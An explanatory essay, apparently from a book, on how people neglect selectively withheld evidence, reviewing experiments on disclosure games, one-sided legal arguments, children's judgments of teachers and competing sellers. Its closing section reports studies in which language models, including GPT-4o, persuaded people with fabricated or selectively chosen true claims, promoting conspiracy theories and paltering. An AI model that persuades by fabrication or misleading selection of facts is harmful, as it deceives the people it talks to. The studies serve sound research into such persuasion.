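In a second experiment, conducted online, each participant made a single set of investment decisions using a record left by earlier participants. Participants also chose between a sure pound and lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries had the true odds of the dice game, and another had the odds a naive reader would infer from the record. Of 202 people in the main version, 47 percent invested exactly as they did with the naive odds, and 25 percent invested even more. Only 3 percent matched their choices with the true odds but not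 those with the naive odds.

These people look far more naive than those in Berlin, but some of those who appear to neglect selection may have misjudged the dice instead, because online participants who had no record also invested too much. Barron and colleagues addressed this by lowering the total needed for success from 22 to 17. People without a record then came closer to the right decisions, but 48 percent of those with a record invested exactly as they did with the naive odds. The record therefore seems to cause much of the error.

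Prompts did not make people less naive in this experiment, whether they answered leading questions designed to show them the flaw in relying on the record or saw a table that drew attention to the projects nobody had funded. People did become less naive when a project depended on two dice instead of three. Enke's reminder may have worked because it called for such a simple correction. Someone who realizes that the record of dice projects is biased must still work out how often two unseen dice will make up the difference.

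### A hundred rounds of experience

People who cannot calculate the odds might still learn from their own results. Enke gave one group six extra tasks at the start and, after every two tasks, told them the true average and what they would have earned. In the eight tasks that followed, they neglected the hidden draws as much as before. Six tasks is not much practice, however. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave people 100 rounds to learn.

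In each round, 134 participants at New York University recommended one of two projects. Project A paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. Project B paid a sure amount that varied by round between 1.25 and 4.75. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants found out whether A was good only if the majority chose A. They didn't know how often A was good or how reliable the computers were, and had to learn this from a record of all earlier rounds.

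For half of the participants, the computers had inside information. Project A was good a quarter of the time, and both computers always recommended it when it was. When it was bad, each computer recommended it a third of the time. A participant's recommendation mattered only if the computers disagreed, which happened only when A was bad, so the best strategy was to always recommend B.

Participants could discover this without any calculation. In an example from Esponda and Vespa, the majority chose A in eight of the first twelve rounds, and A was good in four of those eight. A participant who looks only at these totals will conclude that A is good half the time. But in three of the eight rounds the participant's own recommendation had decided the majority's choice, and A was bad in all three.

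The other participants had computers that made recommendations at random, so they saw a fair sample of results. According to the supplement to *Endogenous sample selection*, those who settled on a consistent strategy recommended A when B paid less than 1.90 on average. With informed computers, this cutoff should have fallen to 1, which means never recommending A, but it rose to 2.29. Participants noticed that A seemed to do well but did not recognize why they were seeing its successes.

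Almost nobody corrected fully for selection, even after 100 rounds. But the average error was smaller than complete naivety would produce, because people reacted more strongly to rounds that their own recommendation had decided. The median participant gave these rounds four to five times as much weight as the others. This was sensible, but it had little effect because such rounds made up only a third of the total.

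Participants also had little to gain from learning. For someone who cared only about average earnings, a naive strategy earned about 94 percent as much as the best one. But weak incentives are not the whole explanation, because participants with random computers had similarly little at stake and still chose fairly well.

The kind of feedback probably mattered more. Receivers in the secret-number game almost stopped overrating silence after 30 rounds, but they saw the withheld number every time. Esponda and Vespa's participants never saw how a rejected project would have turned out. When a recommendation of A went badly, they could blame bad luck, because the record greatly overstated how often A succeeded.

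## One-sided legal arguments and unrepresentative examples

Most of the experiments so far used numbers, letters or colored balls, so participants could in principle calculate how much weight the missing evidence deserved. People can't calculate this for arguments, so someone who hears one side of a divorce has to imagine what the other spouse would say and guess how convincing it would be. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people allow for the missing side when they know they have heard only one.

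### Predicting a jury's votes

In the first of four experiments, students at San Jose State University read about six disputes adapted from real legal cases. In one, a union representative named David Thornton sues a drugstore for false arrest. He had talked to employees on the shop floor for three years when a manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks instead. The union contract allowed the store to require this. Thornton refused, and the manager had him arrested. Thornton's side argues that the store never meant to prosecute him, only to intimidate him. The store's side argues that it was enforcing the contract.

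Thirty-four students acted as jurors. They read a neutral summary of each case and both sides' arguments, then voted for one side without deliberating. About a hundred others read the summary with either one side's arguments or none, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors made the same prediction about one another. Everyone also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number.

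The task made it about as easy as possible to correct for reading only one side's argument. With each case, Brenner and colleagues reminded students that the jurors had read more than the students had. The arguments added no facts to the summary, and a reader could easily guess what the absent side would say.

| What students read | Predicted votes for plaintiff | Width of 90% range | Average error |
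|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Summary and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Summary and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Summary and both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who read the plaintiff's side predicted 2.8 more votes for the plaintiff than those who read the defendant's side. Compared with the summary alone, the plaintiff's arguments raised the prediction in all six cases, and the defendant's arguments lowered it in five. Sophisticated readers would expect a plaintiff's lawyer to argue well, and would raise their prediction only if the arguments were stronger than expected. Since their beliefs average out to the prior, the increases and decreases should roughly have canceled out.

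The bias did not always make predictions worse. Even the jurors overestimated the plaintiff's votes by nearly two, so the students who leaned toward the defendant were about right on average. The gap between the two one-sided groups therefore measures the bias better than either group's accuracy does.

The effect varied from half a vote in one case to almost six in another. It tended to be largest when the jury was evenly split and both sides had persuasive arguments. With only six cases, the correlations are rough, but the pattern makes sense, because a lawyer's argument is unlikely to change many votes when the facts already settle the dispute.

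A lone argument must also be reasonably strong to help its side. According to Brown University (2011), the psychologists Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow found that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely than if they had heard no evidence. One of their examples is a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. Brown's account calls the effect illogical, which it is if the evidence merely happened to come up. But if an advocate had chosen that evidence as the best available argument, a sophisticated receiver would be right to lower their estimate, as they would when a sender in the urn game can find only two As among 50 balls.

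### More confident with less information

Students who read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, at 10.4 votes on average against 11.1. Their ranges should have been wider, because they were unsure about the missing arguments as well as the votes. In a third experiment, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers on video, and those who heard one side again gave slightly narrower ranges, at 7.9 votes against 8.6.

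The jurors had voted before making their predictions, which might have affected their confidence. Brenner and colleagues checked this in a second experiment by having only half of the participants vote. The ranges were equally wide in both groups.

They conclude that confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is. One lawyer's arguments all support the same side, while a second lawyer's arguments conflict with them. Earlier research fits this explanation. Peterson and Pitz found that people predicting a baseball team's wins generally gave wider ranges after learning something that conflicted with what they already knew, such as that a team with good pitching hit poorly. Oskamp (1965) gave people increasing amounts of generally consistent information, and their confidence rose while their accuracy hardly changed.

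The videos also produced a larger bias than the written arguments. Students who saw the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, a gap of 4.9 votes. With written arguments for the same two cases, the gap had been 3.6. The speeches were longer and more lifelike than the written arguments, so either difference could explain the larger bias.

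### Asking how strong the other side is

In the last experiment, 149 Stanford students each read the plaintiff's side of one case and the defendant's side of another. Before predicting the votes, half of them answered an extra question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap in predictions between readers of opposite sides was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it.

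Students who answered the question rated the absent side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read. Brenner and colleagues infer that people fail to consider the missing arguments rather than think them weak. The question may also have worked because students wanted to be consistent, since someone who has just called the two sides equal would find it awkward to predict a lopsided result. Either way, the students already had the knowledge they needed, since nobody told them anything new about the case.

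Most students also understood that one-sided information is a poor basis for confidence. When asked, 60 percent said they would be more confident after reading both sides, and 25 percent said they would be less confident. However, the earlier experiments suggest that people do not apply this principle unprompted.

### One welfare recipient

A story about one person is a sample of one, and the teller has usually picked it for a reason. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a vivid story about someone who abused the welfare system. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made attitudes toward welfare less positive whether or not the experimenters had said the person was typical of welfare recipients.

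Readers can learn much about other recipients from the story only if the person is typical. Being told that the case was atypical should therefore have removed most of the effect, and might even have led readers to think better of recipients in general, since most are different. This is a more extreme failure than in the jury experiments, because people knew that their evidence was unrepresentative and did not have to work out what was missing.

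However, attitudes are harder to check for error than predictions. Someone may dislike a program for allowing any abuse at all, and a single true story shows that it does. The story could also make readers angry without changing their estimate of how common abuse is. The result is good evidence that an atypical example can persuade people, but weaker evidence that they misjudged how typical it was.

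### Naive statisticians

The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin have proposed, as a general explanation for such errors, that people are good at registering the evidence in front of them but bad at asking how it got there. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, compare people to a statistician who describes a sample accurately and then uncritically assumes that the population looks the same. Fiedler (2000), in *Beware of samples!*, argues that people are unable to understand and correct for the process that produced their sample.

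On this view, people can reach a biased conclusion without biased thinking. In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell give the example of people who believe that murder is more common than suicide. Psychologists have traditionally blamed memory, because murders come to mind more easily. But newspapers report more murders than suicides, so a reader who remembered every report equally well could make the same mistake. People's own choices can bias a sample too. A diner who gets sick at a restaurant stops going there, so a bad first impression is less likely to be corrected than a good one.

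The explanation fits the students who predicted the jury's votes, since they responded sensibly to the arguments they read but neglected those they hadn't seen. Juslin and colleagues developed their model to explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. It may also explain the students' confidence, because one lawyer's arguments contain less disagreement than the whole dispute does.

But "lack the ability" is too strong, because the Stanford students more than halved their bias after one question, and Enke's reminder about hidden draws had a similar effect. People also sometimes fill gaps without any prompting. In experiments by Elwin and colleagues (2007), people chose which companies to invest in and learned the results only for those they chose. They earned about as much as people who saw every result. Juslin reports in *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician* that people in such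 tasks fill in the missing results from their own beliefs about what probably happened. This helps only if those beliefs are roughly right.

Prompts do not always work either. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a related error in which people favor the arguments they have seen most often, even when the repetition is obvious and sometimes even after a warning about it. The same paper acknowledges that the theory of metacognitive myopia says that people fail to monitor and correct their evidence, but not what mental process causes the failure. The theory is therefore useful for describing selection neglect but of little use for predicting when people will overcome it.

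### Children who notice what a teacher leaves out

Young children can be quite critical of omissions. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) tested six- and seven-year-olds in *Sins of omission*, and MIT News describes the experiments in *The whole truth*. Each child first explored a toy until they had found everything it could do. Some children had a toy with four functions, including a windup mechanism, lights and music, while others had a nearly identical toy with only the windup mechanism. A puppet teacher then showed another puppet only the windup mechanism. Children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher as much less helpful than the other children did.

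In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. Children who had caught the teacher leaving things out explored the new toy more thoroughly, which suggests that they no longer trusted the teacher to show them everything.

Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, repeated the rating task with videos and had each child rate both a complete and an incomplete teacher on a scale from 0 to 20. The order of the teachers strongly affected the younger children's ratings but not the older children's.

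| Age | Incomplete teacher came | Rating of complete teacher | Rating of incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | first or second | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| 4–5 | second | 17.0 | 10.9 |
| 4–5 | first | 15.9 | 15.4 |

The younger children criticized the omission only if they had already seen a complete demonstration. Seeing a teacher name familiar objects correctly did not help, so having rated a good teacher was not enough. Gweon and Asaba suggest that four- and five-year-olds have trouble imagining, without an example, what the teacher could have done instead. The researchers excluded about a third of the younger children for failing to rate an accurate teacher above an inaccurate one, but the results were the same with those children included.

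Unlike receivers in disclosure experiments, these children knew exactly what the teacher had omitted. In an earlier study from 2011, also described by MIT News, a teacher showed children one of an unfamiliar toy's four functions. The children did not know about the other three and spent most of their time on the one they had seen, apparently assuming that it was the only one. Children who received no instruction discovered more of the toy's functions.

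Their assumption is reasonable if the teacher is helpful, since a helpful teacher would have shown the rest. Adults rely on it too. According to *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, several theories of communication share the idea that listeners routinely expect speakers to be informative enough. Silence in ordinary conversation often means that there is nothing more worth mentioning, whereas in the unraveling argument it means bad news. A selective sender can benefit when listeners interpret silence in the ordinary way.

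### Adults who know why evidence is missing

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, showed that adults can also draw good conclusions from what they do not see. They asked 100 students to imagine studying animals on an island. All of them saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood" and estimated how many animals of other kinds had it. One group learned that the expedition had collected only small birds, and the other that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium.

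The absence of other animals was evidence only for the second group, because the first group's expedition had not looked for them, while the second group's could have turned up a lizard with plaxium and did not. The second group accordingly gave lower estimates for other animals. When Hayes and colleagues also showed students five other animals without plaxium, estimates fell mainly in the first group, because the second group had already inferred that other animals were less likely to have it.

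A later experiment replaced the birds with rocks on an imaginary planet. A robot collected rocks that were all small and all contained plaxium. Either its claw could not hold larger rocks, or a camera had picked out rocks with plaxium. Suppose half of all rocks are small, and two theories are equally likely at first: either only small rocks contain plaxium, or all rocks do. With the claw, the robot could collect only small rocks under either theory, so the theories stay equally likely. With the camera, the chance that the first two rocks are both small is 1 if only small rocks contain plaxium and 1/4 if all do. Bayes' rule then gives the first theory a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80 percent. After six small rocks, it is 98 percent.

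The 225 online participants roughly followed this logic. The two groups made similar judgments after two rocks, but after six and twelve, those with the camera became much more doubtful that large rocks contained plaxium.

People were less reliable when the correction required a further step. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the camera's sample means little. With one large rock for every 25 small ones, the chance of finding nine small rocks in a row is 70 percent even if all rocks contain plaxium, so the probability that only small rocks do rises only to 59 percent. In an experiment with 789 people, Hayes and colleagues told participants which size was rare and showed them a picture of six rocks of the common size and one of the rare size. This did not produce the expected change in the difference between claw and camera. The change appeared only in a later experiment, where the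 researchers raised the imbalance to about 25 to 1 and added a second screen comparing the numbers of large and small rocks side by side.

People also seem to have missed some of the evidence that the plaxium test screened out. The test would have excluded any small birds without plaxium, so 20 positive small birds do not prove that all small birds have it. A statistical model that allowed for this supported less confidence about small birds than the students had. The students noticed that other animals could have appeared and did not, but they were less alert to counterexamples that could never have appeared, which are the kind of evidence a selective sender hides.

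Hayes and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the strongest claims that people are naive statisticians. But they made the sampling rules simple, and participants in the online experiments had to pass a test on the rules before starting. They acknowledge that people outside the laboratory may not understand how evidence was filtered, or even know that it was.

### Buyers who discount and still lean

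In Hayes's experiments, no one was trying to persuade the participants. Hobson and Kachelmeier (2005), in *Strategic disclosure of risky prospects*, studied a market in which an asset had two possible payoffs and the seller disclosed one of them. Buyers allowed for the seller's motives, bidding less when sellers chose which payoff to disclose than when sellers had to disclose one at random. But relative to the asset's expected value, they still paid more after seeing the higher payoff than after seeing the lower one. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees.

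A buyer can be suspicious of a seller and still overpay, as an invented example shows. Suppose an asset has two possible payoffs, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It will pay one of the two with equal probability, and the seller discloses that one of them is 60. If the seller chose which payoff to disclose at random, the hidden payoff averages 50 and the asset is worth 55. If the seller disclosed the higher payoff, the hidden one averages 30 and the asset is worth 45. A suspicious buyer might bid 50, which is less than 55 but still 5 too much in the second case.

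Receivers in the urn game made the same kind of partial correction. People can therefore discount what a selective sender tells them and still show selection neglect. We can only tell whether they discount enough if we know the right answer.

### What makes an omission noticeable

Knowing that information is missing is evidently not enough for people to correct for it well. The students who predicted the jury's votes knew that some was missing, and so did those in Valencia who learned only that the computer hid some draws. People corrected much better when they also had a definite idea of what was missing. The six-year-olds had played with the toy's other functions, and the younger children succeeded once they had seen a complete demonstration. Asking students about the other side's strength worked similarly, because they had to form an opinion of the missing arguments to answer.

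The correction must also be simple once people think of it. Enke's participants could count each missing draw as 70, and Hayes's only had to ask whether a large rock could have turned up. Suspicion of the sender's motives helps less, because receivers can infer from it which way to adjust, as Hobson and Kachelmeier's buyers did, but not how far.

The question people are asked may also matter. The children in Gweon's experiments had to judge the teacher, which draws attention to what a good teacher would have done. Students in the jury experiments had to predict votes, so their attention was drawn to the case. The question cannot be the whole explanation, because children also explored more after an incomplete demonstration. These studies differ from one another in several ways at once, so they cannot establish how much each condition contributes.

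The most practical of these remedies is to ask people about the other side, but Brenner and colleagues tested it on disputes where anyone could guess the opposing arguments. They suggest that having people write out those arguments might reduce the bias further. On an unfamiliar question, such as a moral issue they know only from one side's arguments, readers may be willing to consider the other side but not know its arguments.

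## Whether rival senders protect naive receivers

Courts let both sides speak, so jurors don't have to imagine the other side's arguments. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that, contrary to a common belief, competition between interested parties does not always bring out all the relevant facts. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the receiver needs much less skill and prior knowledge to reach the right decision.

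### How a rival can replace skepticism

Suppose the five-number game has a second sender, who also knows the number but wants the receiver to guess low. Either sender can show the certificate. The receiver is completely naive and guesses 3 if both stay silent. The first sender shows the certificate if the number is 4 or 5, and the second shows it if the number is 1 or 2. If the number is 3, neither gains by disclosing, but the receiver guesses 3 anyway. The receiver is therefore always right, whereas naive receivers who face only the first sender guess 3.6 on average.

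The result holds for any guess after silence, not just 3. The first sender will disclose any number above the guess and the second any number below it, so both stay silent only when the guess is correct. Unlike in the unraveling argument, the receiver doesn't need to be suspicious or know the odds, and only has to believe a certificate when someone shows it.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a choice between two actions. One of the two senders always wants the action that is right for the receiver and can prove the facts that support it. Competition therefore never hurts the receiver in that model, although it can reduce total welfare.

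### Access to the evidence and room to show it

To protect naive receivers, a rival must be able to prove what the other sender hides. If the rival has the certificate only half the time, naive receivers guess 3 for half of the 1s and 2s. Their average guess is then 3.3, so the rival has removed only half of the error.

Most models of rival senders assume that the senders hold the same information. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) instead assume that each sender may or may not receive separate evidence. If disclosure is free and receivers are rational, each sender discloses exactly as much as they would without a rival, so receivers gain only from hearing the second sender's evidence.

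If disclosure is expensive, a second sender can leave a rational receiver worse off, even if the two senders want opposite things. A sender pays to disclose evidence only if silence would give the receiver too low an opinion of their case. Such a sender expects a rival's evidence to partly correct that opinion, so has less reason to pay. Kartik and colleagues see this as a caution about litigation, where preparing evidence is expensive. The effect reverses if senders have to pay for hiding evidence, for instance through fines. Each sender's disclosures then encourage the other to disclose.

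For receivers to learn much from rival senders, both senders must also be able to show enough of the evidence. Suppose the urn game has a second sender who wants receivers to guess yellow, and each sender can show three of the same 50 balls. Whatever the color of the urn, one sender will show three As and the other three Ds about 89 percent of the time. A naive receiver who treats these six balls as a random sample will think red and yellow equally likely. That is the right conclusion from these messages, and far better than the 99 percent certainty that three As alone would produce. The rival corrects the receiver's bias, but the receiver still learns little about the color, which all 50 balls together would almost always have revealed.

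### Competing to be chosen

Firms seldom publish evidence about each other's products, so rivals may not reveal what a seller hides. Competition could still encourage disclosure if customers avoid silent sellers. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested this with 173 people at the University of Nottingham. They played 30 rounds of the secret-number game in fixed roles without feedback.

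Some receivers faced the usual single sender, while others faced two, each with a separate number that only that sender could disclose. Receivers with two senders guessed both numbers and named the sender they preferred. The computer then selected the preferred sender with 75 percent probability and the other sender otherwise. Only the selected sender earned anything, and the receiver's earnings depended on the guess about that sender's number.

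| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1s disclosed | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2s disclosed | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3s disclosed | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4s disclosed | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5s disclosed | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Response gap | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Senders had good reason to disclose more when they had a rival. When one sender disclosed a 2 and the other stayed silent, receivers preferred the one who disclosed in 74 of 78 cases.

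Receivers did not become more skeptical with two senders. They guessed about the same after silence as they did with one sender, although the withheld numbers were now lower, so the response gap grew. Seeing one sender's number beside the other's blank did not help them either. They still earned significantly more than receivers who faced one sender, because they saw more of the numbers and could avoid silent senders. When Sheth removed the advantage of avoiding silent senders by giving both senders equal weight, the remaining gain was only marginally significant.

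Receivers earned more with two senders than with one, but their guesses were no less biased overall. Averaged over all numbers, disclosed or withheld, guesses were 0.18 too high with one sender and 0.22 too high with two. Receivers with two senders knew the exact number more often, but their average error was larger when they did not.

The increase in disclosure may also depend on how the experiment paid receivers. They earned money for accurate guesses, so a disclosed 2 was worth as much to them as a disclosed 5. Shoppers want quality as well as certainty. A naive shopper who expects a silent seller's quality to be 2.2 would rather buy from that seller than from one with a proven 2 at the same price, so sellers with a 2 would lose customers by disclosing.

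Evidence from real markets is mixed. Sheth contrasts the experiment with Jin's 2005 study of health maintenance organizations, a type of American health insurer. In more competitive areas, these insurers became less likely over time to disclose their quality through a national accreditation body. Sheth suggests that they competed on price instead, once they had built local reputations. Zhang's *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (2018) reports that Burks and colleagues found that competition among banks increased voluntary disclosure, especially of negative information.

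### Four sellers and less suspicion

In Sheth's game, a receiver who saw a number had nothing left to infer. Receivers have a harder task when rival senders select from several pieces of evidence. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments of this kind. Zhang describes an earlier version with 160 students at the University of Mannheim.

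Each seller knew the exact value of their product, which was between 200 and 1,000 points. The seller also had ten estimates of that value, scattered around it with a standard deviation of 100, and could show buyers any of them but not alter them. Buyers then bid under rules that gave them a reason to bid what they thought the product was worth, while sellers wanted high bids. In one treatment each buyer faced a single seller. In the other, buyers saw the estimates that four sellers had disclosed, chose one seller and bid for that seller's product.

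| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of shown estimates minus true value | 75 | 46 |
| Average of shown estimates minus bid | 67 | 14 |
| Bid minus true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's average earnings per round | 40.5 | 42.7 |

Competition made the evidence more complete and less flattering, and buyers tended to choose sellers who showed more of it. But with four sellers, buyers corrected for only about a third of the bias in their chosen seller's estimates, compared with about nine tenths of the bias in the estimates they saw with one seller. They also overbid by more, and their earnings hardly rose.

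Zhang then tested three explanations on 93 new participants, who bid on products using messages from the earlier sessions. If buyers had been rewarding sellers for openness, they should have discounted more when their bids no longer affected any seller's pay. If choosing a seller had given them a false sense of control, they should have discounted more when the experimenters chose for them. If they had trusted competition to keep sellers honest, they should have discounted more when the four messages came from sellers who had faced no rivals. In all three tests, the discount averaged below 2 points, compared with 57 in the same rounds of the original one-seller treatment. In the last test, buyers overbid by 56 points.

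The 2025 paper reports that the result replicates and traces it to framing. Merely describing the situation as competitive rather than monopolistic made buyers more naive. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer. A seller could exploit the framing effect by making a market look more competitive than it is.

In another version of the Mannheim experiment, sellers could pay for five extra estimates without buyers finding out. About a third did. Most often, these sellers showed exactly ten estimates, so they appeared to have disclosed everything while leaving out five. With four sellers, those who bought extra estimates averaged 70 points a round after paying for them, compared with 40 for the others. Buyers knew sellers had this option, but still overbid by 19 points with four sellers, compared with 2 points with one.

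In both experiments, each seller described only their own product and could not disclose a fact that a rival was hiding. This is a more ordinary kind of competition than the one in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, so neither experiment tests that argument directly. Zhang also points out that the Mannheim sellers did not have the strongly opposed interests that the argument requires. Competition encouraged disclosure in both experiments, but did not make receivers better at interpreting what sellers left out.

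### Rivals with the same thing to hide

Competitors who disagree about which product is best may still want to hide the same information from customers. Zhang cites Milgrom and Roberts's example of cigarette companies, which would not tell customers about the benefits of not smoking at all. In the five-number game, a second sender who also wants a high guess would hide the same 1s and 2s as the first, so a naive receiver would be no better off. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition in such cases is effective only if receivers are also skeptical.

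Rivals can also share an interest in making comparison difficult. In a market experiment by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), firms chose both how to present their products and what to charge. They kept their presentations different, which confused consumers and kept prices high. This behavior fit tacit cooperation rather than competition. Under tacit cooperation, a firm that made its product easier to compare would face tougher competition from the others.

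In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) analyzed a market where firms compete for customers, some of whom infer too little from a firm's silence about quality. In their model, campaigns that teach consumers to be more skeptical can encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive. Mandatory disclosure restores efficiency but shifts some of the gains from consumers to firms.

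### A stronger advocate on one side

In the five-number game, a sender needs no skill to show a certificate. Skill matters more when senders must find and present many pieces of weaker evidence. Suppose that in the urn game with two opposed senders, the one who favors red shows three As, but the one who favors yellow is a poor advocate and always shows a single D. A naive receiver takes the four balls at face value, so the D lowers their confidence that the urn is red only from 99 to 95 percent. The right answer is still about 53 percent, because almost any 50 balls include a D.

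A sophisticated receiver could allow for the difference in skill, but only if they knew about it. A naive receiver may conclude that the side with less to show has the weaker case. If having a rival also makes receivers less suspicious, as it did in Mannheim, they could be worse off with a weak rival than with none.

### Hearing only one of the rivals

A rival's evidence cannot help people who never see it. Farina and colleagues cite research identifying selective reporting as one of the main sources of media slant. Newspapers with opposite views may together print all the important facts, but someone who reads only one paper is in the same position as the students who read one side of a legal dispute.

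In the five-number game with two opposed senders, suppose all receivers are naive, and half see only what the first sender discloses while half see only what the second does. The first group's guesses average 3.6, as they would without a rival, and the second group's average 2.4. Together, the two senders disclose every number except 3, and the average guess across both groups is exactly right, but each group is wrong in the direction its sender wanted.

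## Chatbots that persuade with true statements

A chatbot that argues for one side resembles the furnace salesman with his chart, but N, the number of facts it can choose from, is far larger, and it can pick new facts to answer each objection. K, the number it can show, is also larger than in an advertisement, because the conversation can continue for as long as the receiver keeps reading.

### Persuading with many facts

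In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 large language models, the systems that produce a chatbot's replies. The conversations covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

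The researchers also randomly varied the persuasion strategy in the models' instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

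Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all versions of the experiment, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75 percent among models that their developers had trained for conversation. These figures don't prove that the extra claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomized the models and instructions, which could also have changed other features of the conversations.

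A sophisticated receiver should often learn little from a long list of favorable facts. Suppose a sender in the urn game has 1,000 balls and can show 25. Even a yellow urn would yield about 100 As, so the sender could almost certainly show 25 As whatever the urn's color. A naive receiver would be practically certain that the urn was red, while a sophisticated one would still put the chance of red at 50 percent.

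Political facts vary more than lettered balls, and someone who hears 25 of them may learn something useful. The experiments measured how far participants' opinions moved, but most political questions have no agreed right answer from which to work out how far they should have moved, so nobody can calculate a response gap.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. However, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

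The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all versions of the experiment, making more false claims was not associated with greater persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. A persuader who stopped lying might therefore be almost as persuasive, provided enough facts supported their position.

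### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on conspiracy theories. They asked American adults to describe one they were unsure about, for example that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants then rated their belief again. An AI fact-checker classed 91 percent of the theories as false and only 2 percent as true, so a rise in belief was usually a mistake.

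In one experiment, with 814 people, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could invent evidence. In another, with 818 people, they removed that permission and added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims.

| | Free to invent evidence | Truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 | 11.0 |
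| False claims when arguing for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Tried to argue for the theory when told to | 97% | 85% |

The truth constraint reduced the model's ability to promote the theories by more than half but had little effect on its ability to discredit them. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and people in the truth-constraint experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But arguing against the theories worked about equally well in both groups, so a difference in how easily people were persuaded is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers did not preregister the truth-constraint experiment separately.

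### Why the constraint weakened the model

GPT-4o did not try to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to do so under the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues reviewed 60 such conversations and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points when the model did not comply.

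When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the effect it had when it was free to invent evidence. That amounts to a rise of about 7.9 points, and the two kinds of conversation together give the overall average:

0.85 × 7.9 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

The constraint reduced the rise in belief by 7.3 points. By this calculation, about 4 of those came from less persuasive arguments and a little over 3 from conversations in which the model did not take its assigned side. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides, but judging by their figures, the less persuasive arguments appear to have mattered at least as much.

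The 7.9-point figure better indicates what a determined but truthful persuader could achieve, since such a persuader would not change sides. However, it comes from a selected sample. The model probably abandoned the theories with the least supporting evidence, so the remaining ones may have been easier to defend.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked only at theories the model was willing to support. Under the truth constraint, arguing for these theories moved belief about 3 points less than arguing against them, which was barely statistically significant. When the model was free to invent evidence, the difference was not significant. True claims can therefore promote a false theory, though they seem to work somewhat better against one.

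### Evidence of paltering

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o paltered under the truth constraint by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

Some of the evidence comes from conversations in which the model was free to lie. In the quarter of those conversations where its claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. The model evidently did not need many false claims to persuade people. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and the model may have been most accurate about theories with more true evidence in their favor.

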